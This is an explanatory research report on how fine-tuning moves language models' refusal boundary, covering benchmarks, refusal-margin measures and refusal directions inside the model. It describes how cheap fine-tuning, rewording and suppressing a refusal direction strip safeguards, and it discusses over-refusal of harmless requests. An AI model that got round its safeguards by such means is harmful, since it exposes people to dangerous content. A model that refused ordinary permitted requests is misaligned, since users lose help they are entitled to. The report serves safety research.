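# How fine-tuning moves the boundary between refused and answered requests in language models

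## What is the boundary between refused and answered requests?

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude answers most requests and refuses some. For example, it will give someone a bread recipe but won't explain how to poison a neighbour. The refusal boundary is the set of requests that the model is equally likely to refuse or answer. Its position depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Further training changes the weights and can therefore move the boundary, even when the new training material is unrelated to harm.

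### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining, which takes most of the computation, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies, one better than the other, and reinforcement learning rewards the better replies among those the model writes itself. Developers often include safety training in these later stages by mixing in harmful requests whose correct reply is a refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) calls the base model "unaligned" and the model that has been through the later stages "aligned".

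The full training process is public for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, two shorter stages on selected text, and then the three kinds of tuning. The instruction-tuning set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has about 2.27 million prompts, of which roughly 90,000 (4%) concern safety.

That small share goes with a large change in behaviour. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set to the Olmo 3 checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved after each training stage. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. After instruction tuning, the rate was 8.9% for the reasoning model and 3.0% for the version without long reasoning. Preference tuning raised the rate in both, and reinforcement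 learning lowered it again, to 7.6% and 3.9%. So the boundary moves in both directions during the developer's training, before any customer gets the model.

Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, usually by somebody else and for a narrower purpose: a clinic wants a model that writes discharge notes, a software firm wants one that knows its code. The usual method takes examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's request $u_i$ and a target reply $a_i$, and looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

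$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

Fine-tuning makes the target replies more probable. If the examples contain no refusals, nothing in the training objective rewards the model for keeping its existing refusals. The same weights produce the replies to every request, so a training step that improves discharge notes can also change the reply to a question about poisons.

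Full-weight fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *DataShield* (2026), a study of how to filter fine-tuning data, uses rank 8 on seven kinds of matrix in each layer, which is fairly typical. Researchers call fine-tuning benign when the data contains nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken the model's refusals.

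### Two errors and one threshold

Requests range from plainly harmless, such as "What is the boiling point of water?", to plainly harmful, such as "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are called borderline. An example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Other requests are ambiguous. A fireworks technician and a bomb-maker could both ask what current and battery are needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. A well-adjusted boundary falls somewhere among the ambiguous requests and leaves the borderline ones on the answered side.

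A model can err in two ways. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer exists. Harmful compliance is answering a request the model should have refused. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) depicts both errors as requests on the wrong side of a "safety decision boundary", with harmless requests on the refusal side and harmful requests on the answering side.

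A toy model illustrates how the two errors trade off. Suppose a language model gives each request a single harm score and refuses any request that scores above a threshold. Let the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve around a higher mean.

| Mean score of harmful requests | Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
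|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

While the harmful mean stays at 2, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Both errors fall in the last row, where the model separates the two kinds of request better. A drop in over-refusal could come from either change, so interpreting it requires knowing how harmful compliance changed.

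### The test sets and the attack success rate

Seeing this in real models requires both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. Most of the harmful requests in this literature come from three collections.

AdvBench (2023) is the oldest of these benchmarks. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open 65-billion-parameter model, describes it as 500 harmful strings that a model should not reproduce. The model's share of safe replies on AdvBench rose from 52% to 82% when the developers added safety tuning. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with 510 behaviours that range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment. Of these, 200 are plain requests modelled partly on AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of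 context and 110 come with an image.

Two more collections test whether models refuse harmless prompts. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten kinds of misleading resemblance to unsafe ones, such as words with two meanings or violence inside a video game. They then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", for example. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, applies the same idea to many more prompts. A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five harmless ones, and a panel of three other models voted on which of those were safe. That left 80,000 borderline prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time refused. Cui and colleagues added 600 toxic prompts so that a model could not score well by answering everything.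 Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, point out that the hard subset and the toxic prompts need opposite scoring because refusal is correct only on the toxic ones.

The trade-off is easy to find on these sets. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. That compares different models, so it does not show the boundary moving within one model. Röttger and colleagues come closer to showing this because they changed only the system prompt. A safety prompt reduced unsafe replies from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model but raised its full refusals of safe requests from 0.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4, by contrast, fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and turned down all but one of the unsafe ones, which looks more like the last row of the table. These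 models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date.

The standard measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful reply. Some studies instead count every reply that is not a refusal. The name comes from research on attacks, where Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage of test cases that elicit a given behaviour. Studies of fine-tuning use the same name for tests without an attacker. For example, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, send the HEx-PHI requests unmodified and have a language model judge the replies.

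Two ASRs are comparable only if they were measured in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the reply alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods, and that many automatic judges were unreliable when a reply began with a refusal and then complied. The test sets also locate the boundary for only a narrow sample of requests. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 78.5% were in English only and very few contained natural conversations with users.

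### How the subject arose

Both errors were familiar by the autumn of 2023; XSTest had appeared that August. In October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presented new evidence that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model from one towards the other. Qi, Zeng and colleagues built HEx-PHI to test this and fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten hostile examples, which cost under $0.20, was enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless data also made both models answer more harmful requests. The researchers trained each model for a single pass on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and replies, and had GPT-4 grade the answers to the HEx-PHI requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama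 2. Dolly, another harmless instruction set, had a similar but smaller effect.

Seth and colleagues credit this work as the first demonstration of the effect, and later papers usually cite it. Its measurements are now out of date, and current ones appear later in this report. Qi and colleagues suggested that either the model forgets its earlier safety training or training for helpfulness works against harmlessness, but they didn't decide between the two. Much of the later research is an attempt to find a better explanation.

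### Where a single line is too simple

A sharp line between refused and answered requests is an idealisation, partly because chat models usually pick their words at random, according to probabilities they compute. The same request can be refused on one try and answered on the next. It is more accurate to give each request $x$ a probability of refusal $p(x)$ and place the boundary where $p(x) = 1/2$. Numerical margins, which measure how far a request lies on either side of the boundary, build on this idea.

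Test results can vary between runs even when the model always chooses its likeliest next token instead of sampling. Latif and colleagues tested the same checkpoints twice this way, with matching recorded settings. A retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above that of its starting point in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other. For their main comparison, they switched to eight sampled replies per request.

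Wording makes the boundary harder to define. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the pyrotechnics question that differ in wording but not in the information requested. OpenAI's o3 model answered the drier one in full and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. Latif and colleagues tried 20 styles of rewording, and the most effective one raised the rate at which a small Qwen2.5 model fulfilled harmful requests from 13.1% to 91.5%. That is a worst case, but it means that a request, in the everyday sense of something a person wants to know, has no single position relative to the boundary, because each phrasing has its own position and some may lie on opposite sides.

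Replies can also be partial. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues needed a third label, besides full refusal and full compliance, for mixed replies, such as one that lectures the user about the dangers of killing time at an airport and then suggests some ways to do it. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, gave such replies to 21.6% of the safe prompts. Replies can also be mixed when a model reasons in writing before it answers, since the visible reasoning may contain harmful material that the final answer withholds.

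OpenAI has since made the partial reply a goal of training. Its earlier models learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues presented in August 2025 and which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the output instead. The model first learns three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and pays the product

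$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A detailed recipe for a weapon gets no reward, however useful it is, because $s = 0$. A bare apology is safe but gets little reward. For an ambiguous request, the reply with the highest reward is often between the two, such as one that gives the general principles without the quantities.

To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the method of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious requests also scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

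A two-sided boundary describes such a model less well. The model still refuses when a user states an intention to do harm, but a broad range of requests now falls between refusal and a full answer, and the responses to these vary in detail. Checking only the first few words for an apology would miss most of that variation. The open models in many fine-tuning studies, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, predate the method, and a two-sided boundary remains a fair approximation for them.

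## How is a request's distance from the boundary measured?

A model is as likely to refuse as to answer a request at the refusal boundary. Researchers measure a request's distance from this boundary with a refusal margin, a score meant to be positive when the model is more likely to refuse and negative when it is more likely to answer. The four common ways to calculate this score differ in how much computation they need and what they count as a refusal, and for some of them a score of zero does not fall on the boundary.

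### Counting refusals

The most direct method is to send a request $x$ to the model $n$ times, with random sampling switched on, and count the refusals $k$. The refusal rate and the margin that goes with it are

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad m_{\text{rate}}(x) = \log\frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}.$$

The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds of refusal, so it is zero when the refusal rate is one half. This measure follows the definition of the boundary exactly, and it works on any model that accepts queries, even if its weights are secret.

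Counting refusals measures distance from the boundary only coarsely. With 25 independent replies, the standard error near the boundary is 10 percentage points. Further away, the count soon reaches 0 or 25 and the margin becomes infinite. Twenty-five refusals out of 25 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate above about 89%, so counting can't show which of two firmly refused requests is nearer the boundary. The rate also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. A low temperature favours the most likely words and tends to push rates towards 0 or 100%.

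### Scoring a refusal phrase

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher can read off the probability of a given phrase without sampling any replies. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a study of how single training examples affect refusals, used the phrase "I can't":

$$s(x) = \log p(\text{“I can't”} \mid x).$$

The score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, is the sum of the probabilities of two spellings, one for each kind of apostrophe. It takes little compute, and because it is continuous, it can distinguish between requests that all have a measured refusal rate of 100%.

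A log-probability is never positive, however, so zero can't serve as the cut-off between refused and answered requests, and the researcher has to fit one from labelled examples. The score can also change for reasons unrelated to whether the model refuses. For example, it falls if a model switches its usual apology from "I can't" to "I'm sorry", even if the model refuses as often as before. This is a particular problem when comparing checkpoints, because fine-tuning easily changes a model's usual wording.

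### Comparing the first tokens

Comparing refusal with its alternative supplies the missing zero. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token $t$ in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit, $z_t$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Guo and colleagues define one set of tokens that signal refusal, $\mathcal R$, and another that signal compliance, $\mathcal C$. At the position where the reply begins, they subtract the highest logit in the second set from the highest in the first:

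$$m_{\text{first}}(x) = \max_{t\in\mathcal R} z_t(x) - \max_{t\in\mathcal C} z_t(x).$$

This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. A margin of 0 means the most likely refusal and compliance tokens are equally probable. A margin of 2 means the refusal token is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the compliance token.

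The result depends on the two lists, and Guo and colleagues do not publish theirs. Some tokens are hard to assign to either list. For example, Llama-3.2 splits "I can't" into three tokens, and the first two could also begin "I can help".

The way of combining the logits matters too. Suppose three refusal tokens have logits of 10.0, 9.8 and 9.7, and the only likely compliance token has 10.2. The formula above gives −0.2, which favours answering. Yet the three refusal tokens together are about twice as probable as the compliance token. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use a version that counts the whole of each set:

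$$m_{\text{sum}}(x) = \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal C} e^{z_t(x)}.$$

For the same logits, this version gives +0.74, which is on the refusal side. Two reasonable versions of the first-token margin can therefore put a request near the boundary on opposite sides of it.

### Comparing whole replies

The fourth measure compares two complete replies. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define the refusal preference margin for a refusal $r$ and a helpful answer $a$ as

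$$m_{\text{pair}}(x) = \log p(r \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x).$$

If the refusal has a log-probability of −4 and the answer −9, the margin is the difference, 5, and the refusal is about 148 ($e^5$) times as likely as the answer. This ratio compares only those two replies. A log-probability of −4 is a probability of about 1.8%, so together they account for less than 2% of the total probability of all possible replies.

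That gap between two particular replies and all possible ones is the source of a bias. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}),$$

where $a_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. No term in the sum is positive, so extra tokens can only lower the total. Helpful answers are usually much longer than refusals. Suppose the answer that scored −9 had 15 tokens, with an average of −0.6 each. A fuller answer of 150 tokens with the same average scores −90, and the margin jumps from 5 to 86. The model is no less willing to help than before. There are countless ways to write a good bread recipe, and each is individually improbable, whereas a model's refusals tend to reuse a few stock sentences. Even a model that nearly always gives the recipe may assign more probability to one stock apology than to any one version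 of the recipe.

Length normalisation divides each log-probability by the number of tokens:

$$m_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{\log p(r \mid x)}{|r|} - \frac{\log p(a \mid x)}{|a|}.$$

If the refusal has 10 tokens, its average is −0.4, and the normalised margin is 0.2 for both the short and the long answer. Normalising removes the length bias, but the margin can no longer be read as odds. It now compares how predictable the two replies are per token, and many tokens in a long answer have little to do with the decision to help.

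Suppose that before fine-tuning, the first token of the refusal has a log-probability of −0.1 (90%) and the first token of the 150-token answer has one of −9 (about 0.01%). If fine-tuning changes these to −2.4 (9%) and −0.1 (90%) and leaves the log-probability of every later token unchanged, the request crosses from refused to answered.

| Margin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 8.9 | −2.3 |
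| Whole replies | 86 | 74.8 |
| Whole replies, length-normalised | 0.20 | −0.09 |

The whole-reply margin still strongly favours refusal after the crossing. The normalised margin has the right sign, but it has moved very little and its sign is partly due to chance. If the later tokens of the answer had averaged −0.7 instead of −0.54, the normalised margin would have stayed positive.

Chen and colleagues use the margin mainly in a proof about how one training step changes it for a harmless request. The bias matters less there because the proof compares the same two replies before and after the step. Length can still distort the change, though. If fine-tuning on chatty text raises the log-probability of each of the answer's 150 tokens by 0.05, the margin falls by 7.5, even if the model has become no more willing to begin the answer.

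### Why the first tokens carry so much of the signal

The first-token margin works well in this example because the whole decision is made at the start of the reply. This is nearly true of older chat models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the HEx-PHI harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

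The opening words of a reply also affect the rest of it. Qi and colleagues forced the base versions of these models to begin each reply with a refusal phrase. Without a forced opening, Llama 2's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when replies had to start with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the corresponding rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. Even a model trained only to continue text seldom follows a refusal with instructions, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

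Fine-tuning appears to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's response to a harmful request. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the chat and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. They argue that training gives a model little reason to change its behavior beyond those tokens. People who write example replies do not start to explain a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it receives no penalty for what it would have written next.

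These results justify measuring the margin at the first token in models that resemble Llama 2, but less so in models trained to write partial answers.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, which can run to many paragraphs, before the reply that the user sees. The first token after the prompt therefore begins the reasoning and may carry no information about the reply.

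Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which refusal or compliance is determined in four open reasoning models. They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, and five final replies from each chain. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing compliance.

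Replies from the same chain of reasoning varied less than replies from different chains, which suggests that the reasoning affects whether the model complies. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation of the scores for a prompt was 0.212 across all chains and 0.108 within a single chain. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.045 across chains and 0.003 within one. Part of this drop is a statistical artefact, because five scores tend to have a smaller standard deviation than 25, especially when one outcome is rare. Results for individual prompts are more convincing. For a request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues drew ten replies from each of five chains written by the DeepSeek model. The model complied fully in every reply from two of the chains and refused in every reply from the other three.

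The counting method is also less precise when the chain determines the outcome, because 25 replies from five chains then carry only as much information as five independent replies. The standard error at the boundary rises from 10 to about 22 percentage points.

To find where the outcome was decided, the researchers took 32 prompts on which the chain clearly mattered, cut the chains off after each sentence, and had the model finish each shortened chain ten times. In the DeepSeek model, the first sentence often decided the outcome. The average score was 0.98 over 15 replies when the chain opened by trying to work out how someone might commit identity theft, and 0.00 when it opened by noting that someone was asking how to do it. All the openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues list begin with "Okay" or "Alright", whichever way the reply went, so a margin measured at the first token would have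 missed the difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was decided more gradually. The two models differ in both size and training, so the comparison does not show which is responsible.

The margin becomes informative again where the visible reply starts. In six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, Weng and colleagues measured how much more the feed-forward layers added to the refusal margin for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The difference was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain of thought. Just before the first visible token, it rose to a median of 16.8, close to the 13.9 they found with reasoning switched off.

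This does not contradict the finding that one early sentence can settle the outcome. A margin built from words such as "sorry" shows whether the model is about to write a refusal, and it has no reason to do so in the middle of its reasoning, even if the refusal is already certain. Researchers should therefore read the margin at the start of the visible reply. That gives the margin for one chain of thought $c$, and the probability for the request as a whole is an average over chains:

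$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(\text{refuse} \mid x, c).$$

Averaging the margins of several chains before converting them to a probability can give the wrong refusal probability. Suppose three equally likely chains give margins of 8, 8 and −2, treated here for simplicity as the log-odds of refusal. The average margin of 4.7 corresponds to a refusal probability of 99%. The correct figure is 71%, obtained by converting each margin to a probability and then averaging.

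### How well the scores agree with labels

All these scores are proxies, so researchers need to check them against judgments of full replies. Habibi and colleagues generated replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and used a language model and human review to label each reply as a refusal or an answer. On a sample of 100, the human and automatic labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.934, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

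The "I can't" proxy covered about 88% of the refusals and missed those with subtler wording. Its AUROC on a balanced sample, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, was 0.764. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.764, the proxy puts nearly one such pair in four in the wrong order. It may be good enough for tracking averages over thousands of requests, but it is a poor way to decide which of two requests is closer to the boundary.

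Two methods of labelling full replies can also disagree. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts in two ways. One method searched the opening of the reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry". The other used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, or 10.6%. Of these, 8,917 contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama-Guard, and the other 736 contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe.

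Some of the safe replies without a refusal phrase are still refusals. Asked for a program to steal a company's data, one model repeated the request and added that this was highly illegal and unethical. The phrase search does not count that reply as a refusal, but the rubric that Habibi and colleagues used probably would, since it includes replies that correct the user instead of helping. Other replies may be safe only because the model misunderstood the request or answered it badly, and a harm classifier cannot separate these from refusals. Lee and colleagues therefore report the two measures separately and never treat "not unsafe" as "refused".

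The disagreement also varies between checkpoints, which is a more serious problem for tracking a moving boundary. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each. Safe replies without a refusal phrase made up 7% of the results. When they repeated the training with some layers frozen, the share rose to 30%. The phrase search alone would have missed most of the effect of freezing the layers, and Llama-Guard alone might have made it look like a return of ordinary refusals.

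Cut-offs can go out of date in a similar way. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using a model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, its AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995. With the original cut-off, however, its accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72, where guessing would give 50%. The scores kept much of their order but shifted together past the cut-off, so a high AUROC does not show that the cut-off is still in the right place. This classifier measures harmfulness, not refusal, but the same could happen to any score without a natural zero, including the log-probability of "I can't".

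### A margin is not a distance

Even a perfectly calibrated margin is a score at the model's output. The distance to the boundary is the smallest change to the input or internal state that brings the margin to zero. For a representation $h$, the vector of activations that the model computes for a request at some layer, it is

$$d(h) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad m(h+\delta) = 0.$$

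If the margin is a linear function of the representation, $m(h) = w \cdot h + b$, the distance is the margin divided by its slope:

$$d(h) = \frac{|m(h)|}{\|w\|}.$$

A request with a larger margin can still be closer to the boundary, because a language model is not linear and its slope can differ from one request to the next. For example, a request with a margin of 6 where the slope is 3 is about 2 units from the boundary, while one with a margin of 4 where the slope is 1 is about 4 units away. The second request has the smaller margin, but the boundary would have to move farther to reach it. These distances are local estimates, because the slope may change on the way to the boundary.

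Margins are also hard to compare between models. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) track a margin similar to the first-token margin through the whole reply. They warn that the same raw value means different things in Qwen and Llama, and they rescale it against reference prompts for each model. Two checkpoints of one model can differ in the same way. If fine-tuning doubled every logit, all the first-token margins would double, but the boundary and every request's distance from it would stay the same. A falling margin is therefore evidence that the boundary is getting closer to a request only if the margin still changes with distance at roughly the same rate.

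For the text of a request, the natural distance is the smallest number of words that must change to turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse. Text changes in whole tokens, so there may be no wording at which the margin is exactly zero. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by a couple of words, yet a model can be almost certain to answer the first and almost certain to refuse the second. Both requests then have large margins, with opposite signs, even though both are very close to the boundary by this measure.

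## What shape does the boundary have inside the model?

To find the smallest shift that moves a request's representation to the boundary, we need to know roughly what shape the boundary has. Inside a model, the boundary is a surface in a space with thousands of dimensions (4,096 in Llama-2-7b). Most researchers start with the simplest assumption, that this surface is flat.

### The flat picture

The idea that the boundary is flat comes largely from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the representations of harmful requests and of harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages, which later papers call the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the representations of harmless requests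 made the models refuse them. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests less often.

If refusal depended only on a request's position along the difference vector $R$, the model would refuse a request with representation $a$ whenever $R \cdot a$ exceeded some threshold $d$. The boundary would then be the flat surface $R \cdot a = d$.

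Suppose the model refuses the request, so that $R \cdot a > d$. A shift $\delta$ brings $a$ to the surface if $R \cdot (a + \delta) = d$, which means $R \cdot \delta = d - R \cdot a$. A dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{R \cdot a - d}{\|R\|}.$$

The two sides are equal only when $\delta$ is parallel to $R$. Substituting $\delta = \beta R$ and solving for $\beta$ gives the smallest shift:

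$$\delta^* = \frac{d - R \cdot a}{\|R\|^2}\, R.$$

In two dimensions, let $R = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and let $d = 10$. A request at $a = (4, 2)$ has $R \cdot a = 20$. The smallest shift that takes it to the surface is $-0.4R = (-1.2, -1.6)$, which has length 2 and ends at $(2.8, 0.4)$. Changing only the first coordinate would take a shift of about 3.3. A second request at $(2, 1.5)$ has $R \cdot a = 12$ and needs a shift of 0.4.

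### Moving each request just far enough

Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, tested this relation and built a training method on it. They computed $R$ for Llama-2-7b-chat from 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests, at the layer where the two groups formed the clearest clusters. For each borderline request that the model refused, they subtracted $\gamma R$ from the representation, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and recorded the smallest $\gamma$ at which GPT-4o judged the reply compliant.

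If the boundary were flat and perpendicular to $R$, that value would be $(R \cdot a - d)/\|R\|^2$, a linear function of $R \cdot a$, and its correlation with $R \cdot a$ would be almost 1, reduced slightly by the coarse steps. Dabas and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.63, so position along $R$ accounts for about 40% of the variation in how far a request had to move ($0.63^2 \approx 0.40$). Curvature, a flat surface tilted relative to $R$, or mistakes by the judge could explain some of the rest.

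Their training method, ACTOR, fine-tunes a single layer and needs no example replies. It gives each request $q$ a target representation,

$$a^{\text{target}}_q = a_q \mp \alpha\, \frac{R \cdot a_q}{\|R\|^2}\, R,$$

with a minus sign for harmless and borderline requests and a plus sign for harmful ones. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the current representation and the target. The targets move along with the model, and the method recomputes $R$ at intervals, so many small steps add up.

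This rule only approximates the smallest shift, because it scales with $R \cdot a$ and ignores the threshold $d$. In the example above, the exact formula moves the two requests by 2 and 0.4, a ratio of five to one. The training rule would move them in a ratio of five to three, so if it moves the farther request by the right amount, it moves the one near the boundary too far. Even so, the rule is better than shifting every request by the same amount. When Dabas and colleagues trained a model that way, it began to write nonsense.

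The training data consisted of the HEx-PHI harmful requests, 210 ordinary ones and 100 borderline ones. The table gives the share of borderline requests that each model answered, averaged over five test sets, and the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that it refused.

| Model | Borderline answered, before | After | Harmful refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
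| Llama-2-13b-chat | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on written replies raised the first figure for Llama-2-7b to 81.3%, with the same 99.0% of harmful requests refused. Four of the five borderline test sets also supplied training examples, though not the same prompts. On the fifth, OKTest, Llama-2-7b still improved from 76.0% to 93.7%. The safety figures are less informative than they look because AdvBench's requests are blunt, and a model could keep refusing nearly all of them while starting to answer harmful requests closer to the boundary.

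The gains in the table came from training layer 13 of Llama-2-7b. Training layer 5 or layer 25 instead left the model answering about 61% of borderline requests, as before. So even if it is useful to treat the boundary as flat, that may hold only in some layers.

### Many directions lead to refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea of a single direction. They searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found whole cones of them with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all combinations

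$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $n$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$, leaving out the zero vector. Every direction in the cone affects refusal.

A cone of refusal directions could exist even if the boundary were perfectly flat. Any shift with a positive component along $R$ would then bring a request closer to refusal, and half of all possible directions have such a component. A shift at 60° to $R$ would have to be twice as long as a shift along $R$ to have the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues provide better evidence for more than one mechanism. They found directions that stay independent under intervention, meaning that changing one does not alter the other's role in later layers. Perpendicular directions are not always independent in this sense, because later layers can turn a shift along one direction into a shift along another.

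Different reasons for refusing also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 is parallel, 0 is perpendicular), and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

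Yet pushing along almost any of them had the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2, a push along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The style of refusal varied with the direction. For example, the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced moral objections.

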